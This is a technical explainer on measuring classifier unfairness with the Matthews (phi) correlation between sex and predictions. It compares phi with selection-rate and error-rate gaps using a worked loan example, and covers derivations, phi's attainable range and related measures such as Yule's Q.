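# The Matthews correlation between sex and a classifier's predictions as a measure of unfairness, compared with differences in error rates

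## What do fairness measures compare when a classifier sorts women and men?

A group fairness measure is a number that compares how a classifier labels one group of people, such as women, with how it labels another, such as men. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers in decisions about loans, job interviews and bail, and the law often limits how far such decisions may depend on a protected attribute such as sex or race. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of the attribute, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Researchers have proposed many group fairness measures, and a single IBM software toolkit contains more than 70, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2023).

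One approach is to correlate sex with the predicted label. The Matthews correlation coefficient, written φ here, measures this correlation as a number between −1 and 1. Another approach is to compare how often the classifier is right about women and about men, separately for people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative. The two approaches can give different results for the same classifier because only the second uses the true labels.

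### Labels and the confusion matrix

A binary classifier uses the available facts about a case to assign it one of two labels. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a classifier as a function that turns observed features X into a guess Ŷ about a target Y, which is unknown at the time. For a loan, the features might be income and credit history, and the target is whether the applicant will repay. Y is the true label and Ŷ is the predicted label. Many classifiers first compute a score and then apply a threshold, but the measures discussed here use only the final label.

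Each applicant has one of two true labels and one of two predicted labels, which places them in one of four cells in a table called the confusion matrix. In the loan case, we assume the bank approves everyone with a positive predicted label and refuses everyone else.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

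Now suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 500 of the men and 300 of the women would repay. These invented figures serve as the running example from here on.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Women | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 | 1,000 |

Each row lists the four counts in one sex's confusion matrix, the layout that Gursoy and Kakadiaris use for their own fairness test. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, instead stack the two matrices and call the result the fairness–confusion tensor. They show that most common group fairness definitions are simple functions of its eight counts. Both φ and the error-rate comparisons can be computed from these counts alone.

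The example assumes that the true label is known for all 2,000 applicants, including the 1,240 whom the bank refuses, but a real bank never finds out whether a person it turned away would have repaid. Repayment is still one of the better true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, contrast it with past hiring decisions, where the "true" label is itself a human judgement and may already contain discrimination.

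### Four rates, and the direction of every gap

Raw counts are hard to compare when groups differ in size, so fairness measures compare shares. Four shares are relevant here, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, so it is the same for any classifier. The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier labels positive, rightly or wrongly. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the bank's approval rate among people who would repay. The true-negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is its refusal rate among people who would not repay.

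| Rate | Formula | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / total | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / total | 0.31 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| True-negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Many papers report the false-positive rate, which is 1 − TNR, or the false-negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. Using these rates flips the sign of a gap but doesn't change its size. If women have a higher false-positive rate than men, their TNR gap is negative.

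In the last column of the table and throughout this report, woman = 1, man = 0, the positive label = 1, and every gap is women minus men. A negative selection-rate gap therefore means that women receive the positive label less often, and φ is negative in the same cases. Conventions differ between software packages. AIF360, the IBM toolkit, subtracts the privileged group's selection rate from the unprivileged group's, which matches the convention here if women count as the unprivileged group. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to the open-source package Fairlearn, defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest. By that definition, the difference in the loan example is 0.14, and it would still be 0.14 if the rates for women and men were swapped.

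A negative value indicates a disadvantage for women only if the positive label benefits the person who receives it. The positive label is a benefit in lending but usually not in risk assessment, and *Classification* warns that this reversal is a frequent source of confusion. For example, judges in Broward County, Florida, used a score called COMPAS when setting bail, and its positive label is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. In the data that Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* analyses, 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants scored as medium or high risk. Subtracting the White rate from the Black rate gives a gap of about +0.25, and here the positive value indicates a disadvantage for Black defendants.

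The coding also allows only two groups. If an applicant file has a third gender category, each pair of groups needs its own comparison.

### Two tables from the same applicants

Adding the eight counts together in different ways gives two different two-by-two tables. Ignoring sex leaves prediction against truth:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 640 | 120 | 760 |
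| Refused | 160 | 1,080 | 1,240 |

This is the ordinary confusion matrix for all applicants, and it shows the classifier's accuracy. The classifier correctly classifies 640 + 1,080 = 1,720 of the 2,000 applicants, or 86%.

Ignoring the truth instead leaves prediction against sex:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 310 | 450 | 760 |
| Refused | 690 | 550 | 1,240 |

This table shows only how closely the decision is associated with sex. Accuracy has no meaning here, because being a woman does not make an approval or a refusal correct.

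The Matthews coefficient is best known as a score for how well a classifier's predictions match the truth, where a value near 1 means an excellent classifier. Here, φ is the same formula applied to predictions and sex, so a value near 1 or −1 means that sex almost entirely determines who gets a loan. The two uses are easy to confuse, and *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that researchers have not kept them separate, using the coefficient both to check whether two events coincide, as a prediction should with the truth, and to measure whether two events depend on each other at all.

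Neither table can replace the other. If all 160 wrongful refusals had been of women, the women's true-positive rate would drop to 140 out of 300, about 47%, and the men's would rise to 100%. But the prediction-against-truth table for all applicants would not change. Similarly, the prediction-against-sex table would be the same if the bank had approved a different 310 women, including far more who would default.

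### Independence and separation

Two requirements from the fairness literature correspond to these different ways of cutting the data. Let A stand for sex.

Independence is the requirement that predictions be statistically unrelated to the protected attribute. In symbols it is Ŷ ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is independent of". For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this comes down to equal selection rates:

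P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of approval given that the applicant is a woman. The condition is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe it as group membership having no correlation with the decision, which is why φ belongs with this requirement. Bargh and colleagues prove that selection rates are equal exactly when a group's share of the positive predictions matches its share of the population, and report that Dutch investigators have checked student-grant profiling this way. In the loan example, women are 50% of the applicants but 41% of those approved.

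Separation is the requirement that predictions be unrelated to the protected attribute among people with the same true label, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Hardt and colleagues introduced it under the name equalized odds. For two labels and two groups it consists of two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

The equation for Y = 1 requires equal true-positive rates, and the one for Y = 0 requires equal false-positive rates and therefore equal true-negative rates. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for Y = 1 and so applies only to people who would repay.

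Separation requires independence both among the people who would repay and among those who would not. Among the 800 who would repay, the bank approves 240 of 300 women and 400 of 500 men, which is 80% of each. Among the 1,200 who would not, it approves 70 of 700 women and 50 of 500 men, which is 10% of each. *Classification* justifies this split on the grounds that a lender may accept more people from a group in which more people have a claim to be accepted, if the true label is a fair stand-in for that claim. The argument depends on how good the stand-in is, and the textbook adds that many real target variables reflect existing injustice.

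Testing independence requires only a table of predictions against sex. Testing separation requires a table of predictions against true outcomes for each sex, because a single table for all applicants doesn't show how the errors are divided between women and men. An auditor can therefore test independence from a list of decisions and each applicant's sex, without knowing who would have repaid. In Hilde Weerts's course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, the code for comparing selection rates passes the true labels to the software, with a comment that the function ignores them. Bargh and colleagues link the popularity of statistical parity in legal and professional frameworks to the fact that it doesn't require true labels, since reliable ones are often scarce.

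A third common requirement, sufficiency, is that a given prediction be equally likely to be correct for each group. The loan example fails it, because 89% of the approved men would repay, against 77% of the approved women. Sufficiency can be checked from the same eight counts as the other requirements, but it plays no part in the comparison between φ and the error-rate gaps.

Independence and separation share one limit. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of true label, predicted label and group, and not on the features or the inner workings of the classifier. Two banks with the same eight counts get the same φ and the same gaps, even if one feeds sex into its model and the other has never recorded it.

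The loan classifier satisfies separation exactly but violates independence. A woman who would repay has the same 80% chance of approval as a man who would repay, yet the bank approves 140 fewer women than men out of 1,000 of each. Weerts finds a similar gap in a synthetic hiring data set, where the model selects 14.9% of the women and 22.6% of the men, and concludes that nobody can tell whether the disparity is a problem without further context. For the loans, the missing context includes why 500 of the men would repay but only 300 of the women would.

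## What does the Matthews correlation between sex and predictions capture?

The Matthews correlation between sex and predictions, φ, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. One column records whether each applicant is a woman, and the other records whether the bank approved the loan. φ therefore captures how closely approval and sex go together across the whole pool of applicants. The four counts in the table of predictions against sex are enough to compute it:

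φ = (women approved × men refused − women refused × men approved) / √(women × men × approved × refused)

For the loan classifier this gives

φ = (310 × 550 − 690 × 450) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 760 × 1,240) = −140,000 / 970,773 ≈ −0.144

The first product in the numerator is the number of approved women (1 and 1) times the number of refused men (0 and 0), the applicants whose two codes match. The second is the number of refused women times the number of approved men, whose codes differ. The denominator scales the result so that −1 would mean that the bank approved every man and refused every woman.

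Approved women take the place of true positives in the Matthews accuracy score, and refused men take the place of true negatives. Software that computes the accuracy score will therefore return φ if the user supplies sex instead of the true labels.

### From Pearson to Matthews

The coefficient is much older than machine learning. In the 1880s M. H. Doolittle rated a meteorologist's tornado forecasts with a statistic equal to φ². In 1900 Karl Pearson studied the correlation of traits that fall into classes, and in 1909 the anthropologist Franz Boas applied the ordinary correlation formula to two-by-two tables. Udny Yule discussed the coefficient in a 1912 paper on measuring association between two attributes. The biochemist Brian Matthews used the same formula in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of an enzyme, and machine learning researchers took the name from him. Sex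 and a loan decision are attributes in Yule's sense, so using φ to measure the association between them is closer to Yule's purpose than to Matthews's.

### The link to the selection-rate gap

φ is the selection-rate gap multiplied by a factor that depends only on the share of women and the overall selection rate. Let π be the share of women among the applicants, q the overall selection rate, w the women's selection rate and m the men's.

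A variable coded 0 or 1 has a variance equal to its share of ones times its share of zeros. The variance of sex is therefore π(1 − π), and the variance of the predictions is q(1 − q). The covariance is the share of applicants who are both women and approved, πw, minus the share one would expect if sex and approval were unrelated, πq. Because q = πw + (1 − π)m,

covariance = πw − π[πw + (1 − π)m] = π(1 − π)(w − m)

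A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so

φ = (w − m) × √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) )

In the loan example, π is 0.5 and q is 0.38. The covariance is 0.25 × (−0.14) = −0.035, the factor is √(0.25 / 0.2356) ≈ 1.03, and φ is −0.14 × 1.03 ≈ −0.144. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the middle step, that for a binary attribute and a binary prediction, the absolute gap equals the absolute covariance divided by the variance of the attribute. Here the absolute gap is 0.035 / 0.25 = 0.14.

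φ always has the same sign as the gap, but the two can differ in size. Suppose women made up 10% of the applicants and the bank still approved 31% of women and 45% of men. The gap would still be −0.14, but φ would shrink to about −0.085, because the lower approval rate would apply to fewer people.

φ also differs from the gap in being symmetric, which means that swapping the roles of sex and approval leaves it unchanged. The gap compares approval rates between the sexes. One can also compare the sex mix between decisions: women are 40.8% of the approved and 55.6% of the refused, a difference of −0.149. The size of φ is the geometric mean of these two differences, √(0.140 × 0.149) ≈ 0.144.

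In the second comparison, φ serves as a measure of how much a decision reveals about the applicant's sex. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes non-discrimination partly as a requirement that nobody can predict the protected attribute from the predictions. In the loan example, someone who sees only the decisions could guess "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal. They would be right for 450 + 690 = 1,140 of the 2,000 applicants, or 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

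### What zero means, and what the square measures

φ is zero exactly when independence holds, as long as the pool includes both sexes and the bank approves some applicants and refuses others. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) rely on this equivalence in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*. If the bank approves everyone, the denominator of φ is zero and the formula has no value. A common convention sets φ to 0 in that case, which agrees with a gap of zero.

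Even if φ = 0 for the whole pool of applicants, a bank could favour men in one city and women in another. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove that the pool can almost always be split into groups with opposite biases like these. Suppose the bank's classifier decides from applicants' features, and these carry some information about sex. The first group contains the approved applicants whose features make them more likely than average to be women, and the refused applicants whose features make them less likely. The second group contains everyone else. Approval correlates with being a woman in the first group and tends to correlate with being a man in the second.

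The proof gives a minimum for the average size of the covariance across two such groups. This minimum is above zero unless the features carry no information about sex or the classifier gives everyone the same label. So no useful classifier can have φ = 0 in every subgroup that someone might choose after seeing the decisions. An auditor checking subgroups has to name them in advance.

The square of φ is the share of the variance in predictions that is associated with sex. The total variance is 0.2356. If we replace each applicant's prediction with the selection rate for their sex, the variance falls to π(1 − π) × gap² = 0.25 × 0.0196 = 0.0049. Dividing 0.0049 by 0.2356 gives φ² ≈ 0.021, so about 2% of the variance is associated with sex, and the other 98% is variation among applicants of the same sex.

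The 2% figure and "140 fewer approvals per 1,000 women" describe the same classifier. The 2% measures neither the share of decisions that sex influenced nor the number of applicants who would get a different decision if their sex were different.

In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) study skin tone, which has no natural dividing line, and look for the grouping that maximises the variance between groups. For two groups, they show that this variance equals π(1 − π) × gap², the numerator of φ². It is larger when the gap is large and the groups are similar in size, so that the gap affects many people. The overall rate of positive labels is the same wherever the line falls, so the two-group division that maximises the variance also maximises φ².

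Multiplying φ² by the number of applicants gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if the two variables were unrelated. If approval were unrelated to sex, the bank would have approved 380 women and 380 men and refused 620 of each. Every actual count is 70 away from its expected value. Adding up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count, gives

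70²/380 + 70²/380 + 70²/620 + 70²/620 ≈ 41.6 = 2,000 × φ²

Chi-squared, the usual basis for a significance test, grows with the number of applicants. Ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would raise it to 416 but leave φ at −0.144.

### Does φ miss nonlinear dependence?

A common objection to correlation as a fairness measure is that it detects only linear dependence. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) calls this a major drawback of the Pearson coefficient, because two variables can be strongly dependent and still have zero correlation. For example, a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero correlation with its own square, even though it completely determines that square.

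They propose the Rényi correlation, also called maximal correlation, as a replacement. It is the largest correlation that anyone can produce by transforming the two variables:

ρ = sup E[f(A) g(Ŷ)], where f(A) and g(Ŷ) each have mean 0 and variance 1

Here "sup" means the highest value over all functions f and g, and E means the average. This measure is zero only if the two variables are independent.

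The objection doesn't apply to φ, because both variables are binary. A function of a binary variable has only two points, and a straight line passes through any two points, so every such function is linear. If f(A) has mean 0 and variance 1, it must therefore be the standardised version of sex or its negative, and the same is true of g(Ŷ) and the prediction. The correlation between f(A) and g(Ŷ) is then either φ or −φ, and the Rényi correlation is the larger of the two, |φ|.

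A theorem that Baharlouei and colleagues quote from Witsenhausen (1975) gives a way to check this. Divide the share of applicants in each cell of the table by the square root of the product of its row share and column share. The Rényi correlation is the second-largest singular value of the resulting matrix. For the loan data the matrix is:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.356 | 0.620 |
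| Men | 0.516 | 0.494 |

The largest singular value of a matrix built this way is always 1, and the product of the two singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant is 0.356 × 0.494 − 0.620 × 0.516 ≈ −0.144, so the second singular value is 0.144.

The objection does apply to scores. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. Half the women score 0.4 and half score 0.6, while 80% of the men score 0.55 and 20% score 0.3. Both sexes have a mean score of 0.5, so the correlation between sex and score is zero. But the bank approves 50% of the women and 80% of the men. An auditor who computes the correlation from scores can miss a gap that would show in φ computed from the final labels.

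Baharlouei and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they trained logistic regression models with different penalties for dependence on the protected attribute. On two standard data sets, Adult and Bank, the Pearson penalty usually could not reduce the gap between the groups' selection rates below a certain limit, however heavily they weighted it. The Rényi penalty did better, especially at high levels of fairness. They also tested attributes with more than two categories, such as combinations of gender and race, which have no single φ.

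### Covariance and correlation in other fairness methods

Several fairness methods use covariance or correlation with a protected attribute, mostly as a constraint on a classifier. An early method, published by Zafar and colleagues in 2015, limits the covariance between a binary attribute and an applicant's position relative to the classifier's decision boundary. That position is a continuous number, so the method has the weakness shown in the score example.

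Alabdulmohsin and Lucic avoid this problem by constraining the final decisions. Their algorithm changes a trained classifier's decisions as little as possible to meet a fairness condition. In one version, each approval counts as 1 − π for a woman and −π for a man, and the total divided by the number of applicants must be close to zero. For the loans, this value is (310 × 0.5 − 450 × 0.5) / 2,000 = −0.035, which is the covariance from before. Unlike the main version of the algorithm, this one doesn't require the user to tune a target selection rate, but it works only for attributes with two values.

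Luo and colleagues address a harder case, in which one organisation prepares data that others will use to train classifiers. They want to guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that no classifier trained on the prepared data will have a selection-rate gap above a chosen limit. They can't test every possible classifier, so they look for the one with the largest gap. Because the variance of sex is the same for every classifier, this is also the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with sex. In practice they train a model to predict sex from the prepared data, measure its gap on separate data, and accept the preparation only if the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap is below the limit. In tests on three real data sets, six competing methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately.

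*FAIRSPLIT*, by Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), also starts from the link between covariance and the gap. It divides a neural network's internal representation of each case into a part the classifier may use and a part that absorbs information about the protected attribute. It proves that a version of the selection-rate gap cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence. In the form the theorem uses, HSIC for two binary variables is essentially the squared covariance. The bound is limited as evidence about decisions because it applies to the groups' average raw outputs, not their selection rates, and groups with equal averages can have unequal selection rates. It also becomes looser as the smallest group shrinks. One factor in the bound can be as large as 2.8 when two groups are equal in size, and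 14 when one is a tenth of the population.

A limit on covariance also limits the gap, but it does not limit φ to the same extent, because φ also depends on the overall selection rate q, which varies with the classifier. Suppose a bank approves 20 of 1,000 men and none of 1,000 women. The gap is only −0.02, which would satisfy many limits, but φ is about −0.10.

*Normalise for Fairness* (2022) also uses correlation to measure unfairness. It correlates numerical predictions with a variable that is 1 for members of a given group and 0 for everyone else, and interprets the result as a systematic tendency to score that group higher or lower. The paper leaves the true labels out of its second measure, the mutual information between predictions and group, because comparing predictions with the labels would assume that the labels are unbiased. The same reasoning supports using φ when the "true"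 labels come from past decisions, which may be biased.

In *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) use a measure similar to φ, but they correlate the protected attribute with whether the classifier wrongly labelled a person as high risk, instead of with the prediction itself. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) contains the same kind of measure. Mendez and Kampik present it as a measure for equalized odds, but it can differ from zero when equalized odds holds exactly. In the loan example, the false-positive rate is 10% for both sexes, but more of the women would not repay, so the bank wrongly approves 70 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men. The correlation between sex and wrongful approval is therefore +0.042.

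None of these works calls its measure a Matthews correlation. Few papers appear to use that name for the correlation between a protected attribute and predictions, so a reader who wants comparable results can search for "Pearson correlation", "covariance" or "phi coefficient".

### Comparing Matthews scores within each sex

When the Matthews correlation does appear in fairness work, it usually refers to the accuracy score. *Fair for a few* (2025), which deals with data sets where both the labels and the groups are unbalanced, uses it to score a classifier's performance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a measure of classification quality that supports the objective of robustness.

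An auditor can use the accuracy score to measure fairness by computing it separately for each group and comparing the results. R Documentation's *Matthews Correlation Coefficient parity* describes a function that does this by giving a reference group the value 1 and every other group a value relative to it. A value below 1 means that the classifier predicts less well for that group than for the reference group. Requiring equal scores is also called φ-fairness, but that φ is not the one discussed here.

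For the loan classifier the two scores are

men: (400 × 450 − 50 × 100) / √(450 × 500 × 500 × 550) ≈ 0.70

women: (240 × 630 − 70 × 60) / √(310 × 300 × 700 × 690) ≈ 0.69

With men as the reference group, women get a value of 0.99, which is almost perfect parity, even though φ between sex and predictions is −0.144. Both results can hold because each sex's score measures how well predictions match repayment within that sex and doesn't depend on whether the bank approves more men than women.

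The two scores are not exactly equal, although the classifier has the same true-positive and true-negative rates for both sexes. The reason is the scaling factor derived above, with truth now in the place of sex. Within each group, the score is

(TPR + TNR − 1) × √( b(1 − b) / (s(1 − s)) )

where b is the group's base rate and s its selection rate. The first part is 0.7 for both sexes, but the second depends on how many people in the group would repay. If only 5% of the women would repay and the error rates stayed the same, the women's score would fall from 0.69 to about 0.45. A difference between within-group scores can therefore reflect different base rates and not different error rates.

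*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the hospital discharge summaries of 859 patients in Sydney. The best model's Matthews score was 0.91 for women and 0.87 for men, a ratio of 0.96, which is well above the study's threshold of 0.80. The published rates imply that the model flagged 41 of 273 women and 82 of 586 men, which gives a φ between sex and the model's flag of about +0.014. Both uses of the coefficient therefore show little difference between the sexes.

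They give very different results for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. The model's Matthews score was nearly the same for these patients (0.87) as for non-Indigenous patients (0.88). But the published rates imply that the model flagged 32 of 76 Indigenous patients (42%) and 91 of 779 others (12%). With Indigenous patients coded as 1, φ is about +0.25.

The model flagged a larger share of the Indigenous patients than of the others, although the article describes them as having a lower rate of positive predictions. The figures it lists under demographic parity, 0.579 and 0.883, match the shares of patients whom the model did not flag. Much of the difference in flagging reflects the manual review of the records, which identified injecting drug use in 46% of the Indigenous patients and 15% of the others.

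## How should its sign and size be read?

The sign of φ shows which sex receives the positive label more often, and the size shows how closely sex and the label go together. The sign depends on which sex and which label are coded as 1, and papers differ on this. The size also depends on the share of women among the applicants and on the overall selection rate, so in some pools φ is only −0.23 even when the bank refuses every woman.

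### The sign

When women and approval are both coded as 1, a negative φ means the bank approves women less often than men. Coding men as 1 instead would change the loan classifier's φ from −0.144 to +0.144. Also coding refusal as 1 would change it back to −0.144.

Published conventions differ. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) compute φ between a protected attribute and the labels in training data, coding the privileged group and the favourable label as 1. A positive value therefore means that the privileged group gets the favourable label more often, and the loan example would be +0.144. They choose the favourable label by its effect on the person, so "no recidivism" is favourable, whereas the positive label of the COMPAS score is a prediction of reoffending.

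In the US census data used in *DispaRisk* (Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala, 2024), the share of men with incomes above $50,000 minus the same share for women is +0.077, while φ is −0.159. Both figures show the same advantage for men, despite their opposite signs. The signs are easy to confuse, and at one point the paper's text drops the minus and describes a positive correlation of 0.159.

As the COMPAS case showed, the sign doesn't show which group is worse off. If a benefits office flagged 310 of 1,000 women and 450 of 1,000 men for suspected fraud, φ would again be −0.144, but the men would be worse off. Even a loan may not benefit the 70 women and 50 men in the loan example who would default.

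Some labels are neither a benefit nor a burden. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls an outcome "polar" if one of its values is better than the other, and holds that discrimination can occur only with polar outcomes. Vasquez and colleagues also compute φ for photographs labelled by occupation, apparently coding people not perceived as masculine as 1. It is −0.099 for "lawman" and +0.121 for "nurse". The signs show which group has each label more often, but concluding that either group is worse off for it requires a further argument.

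### More than two groups or labels

A correlation can have a direction only if the categories of each variable have an order. Two categories can always be ordered, because an event either happens or does not, but three genders or three types of loan have no natural order. Wermuth (2025), in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, concludes that a measure for such variables can show only the strength of an association, not its direction.

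Cramér's V is the most common choice. It rescales the chi-squared statistic by the number of applicants n and the size of the table:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(rows − 1, columns − 1)) )

For two sexes and two decisions, V is φ without its sign, which is 0.144 for the loans. Suppose that 100 non-binary applicants join the 2,000 men and women. V is 0.16 whether the bank approves 20 of them, a lower rate than the women's, or 56, a higher rate than the men's.

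An auditor can recover the direction by computing a separate φ for each comparison. Žliobaitė's survey lists three options: comparing every pair of groups, each group with everyone else, or each group with one reference group. After conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest result. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) also reports a figure for each category, but squares the correlations, which removes the sign.

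V can also be small when an association is strong. Wermuth tabulates Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. About 95% of the Jews and 99% of the Muslims in the table live in Germany, yet V is only 0.13. V cannot come close to 1 with these totals because all three countries are mostly Christian. The totals can limit φ in the same way.

### What 0, 1 and −1 mean

A Matthews correlation of 0 between sex and predictions means that the two are independent, and a value of 1 or −1 means that the predictions divide people exactly by sex. When the same coefficient is used to measure accuracy, 1 is the ideal and 0 is no better than chance.

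Knowing what counts as a high or low accuracy score is little help in judging the size of φ between sex and approval. The accuracy score for all 2,000 loan applicants together is 0.71, which is respectable. A φ of −0.71 between sex and approval, at the same overall selection rate, would mean that the bank approved about 4% of women and 72% of men. A classifier with an accuracy score of 0.14 would be close to useless, but a φ of −0.144 corresponds to 140 fewer approvals per 1,000 women than per 1,000 men.

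### The attainable range

φ can reach −1 or 1 only in particular pools of applicants. To see why, let J be the share of all applicants who are both women and approved. As before, π is the share of women and q is the overall selection rate. Then

φ = (J − πq) / √( π(1 − π) × q(1 − q) )

With π and q fixed, only J can vary. It cannot exceed the share of women or the share of approved applicants, so its highest value is the smaller of π and q. Its lowest value is 0 if there are enough men to fill all the approvals. Otherwise, some approvals must go to women, and its lowest value is π + q − 1.

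Inserting these limits into the formula gives the attainable range. When there are enough men to fill all the approvals, the lowest value is

φ_min = −√( πq / ((1 − π)(1 − q)) )

When there are not enough, the fraction under the root turns upside down. The highest value follows in the same way. If the bank approves no more people than there are women, it is

φ_max = √( q(1 − π) / (π(1 − q)) )

and otherwise this fraction also turns upside down.

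The table shows what happens to φ when the bank refuses every woman.

| Women among applicants | Approved overall | φ if no woman is approved | Selection-rate gap in that case | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 38% | −0.78 | −0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 50% | −0.33 | −0.56 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 5% | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.11 | −0.11 | 1.00 |

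In the third row, 1,000 applicants would include 100 women and 900 men. The bank approves 500 of the men and refuses the other 400 and all the women. Everyone approved is a man, but you can infer little about an applicant's sex from a refusal, because 80% of the people refused are men too. In the fourth row, the bank approves so few people that it refuses 90% of the men.

φ reaches −1 only if the share of approved applicants equals the share of men, and 1 only if it equals the share of women. Both values are possible in the same pool only when women are half the applicants and the bank approves half of them.

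The range can also be lopsided. In the Sydney hospital study, about 9% of the patients were Indigenous and the language model flagged about 14% of all patients. With those shares, φ between Indigenous status and the flag could lie between −0.13 and +0.76. The actual value of +0.25 is a third of the maximum. A value of −0.13 would have meant that the model flagged no Indigenous patients.

In *Network Constraints on the Mixing Patterns of Binary Node Metadata*, Cinelli, Peel and colleagues (2019) encounter the same limits when they measure whether people in a social network tend to link to others of the same gender. They note that researchers know about the narrower range but often overlook it. Their main text gives one formula for each end of the range, but each formula fits only one of the two cases above. For the loan figures, their formula for the minimum gives −1.28, which is impossible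 for a correlation. Inverting the fraction gives the correct value, −0.78.

### Equality or dependence?

In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth argue that φ's limited range results from a deeper problem, which is that φ measures how close two events are to being the same event rather than how strongly one depends on the other.

Their opening example is a table that Yule analysed in 1912, from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93.

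| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 197 | 2 | 199 |
| Unvaccinated | 139 | 19 | 158 |

About 1% of the vaccinated patients died, compared with 12% of the unvaccinated. φ is only 0.23 for this seemingly strong relationship, whereas two other measures, Yule's Q and Cole's coefficient, are 0.86 and 0.83.

φ would be 1 only if every vaccinated patient had recovered and every unvaccinated patient had died, so that "vaccinated" and "recovered" described exactly the same people. But only 21 patients died, and 158 were unvaccinated. Even if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated, φ would have been 0.28.

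Pohle and colleagues define perfect dependence more loosely. Two events are perfectly dependent if at least one of the four cells in their table is empty. In the loan example, an empty cell for approved women would count as perfect negative dependence, however many men the bank also refused. They then list five properties that a good measure of dependence should have:

- It lies between −1 and 1.
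- It is 0 exactly when the events are independent.
- It reaches −1 or 1 exactly when they are perfectly dependent.
- It moves further from 0 as the dependence grows, with the totals held fixed.
- It is symmetric, and it changes sign when one event is replaced by its opposite.

φ has all of these properties except the third.

They conclude that φ suits the evaluation of a classifier's accuracy, because a perfect classifier's predictions match the truth, but that nobody should use it to measure dependence. Their case study uses a 2018 survey of American students, in which 60% had drunk alcohol and 1% had used heroin. For that pair, φ could therefore not have exceeded about 0.08, even if every heroin user had also drunk alcohol. For most pairs of drugs in the survey, φ was close to 0 while the other two measures were high.

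A bank that refuses every woman excludes women completely, whether it approves most of the men or only a few. But φ is lower when it approves only a few, so anyone who reads φ as a percentage of the worst possible case will underestimate the exclusion.

### Yule's Q and Cole's coefficient

Yule's Q uses the same two products as φ, but it divides their difference by their sum:

Q = (women approved × men refused − women refused × men approved) / (women approved × men refused + women refused × men approved)

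For the loans, Q is (170,500 − 310,500) / (170,500 + 310,500) ≈ −0.29. Among randomly drawn pairs of one woman and one man in which the bank approved exactly one of the two, the approved person is the woman in 35% of pairs and the man in 65%. Q is the woman's share minus the man's.

Q is also a rescaled odds ratio. It equals the odds ratio minus 1, divided by the odds ratio plus 1. The odds of approval are 310 to 690 for women and 450 to 550 for men, so the odds ratio for women relative to men is about 0.55.

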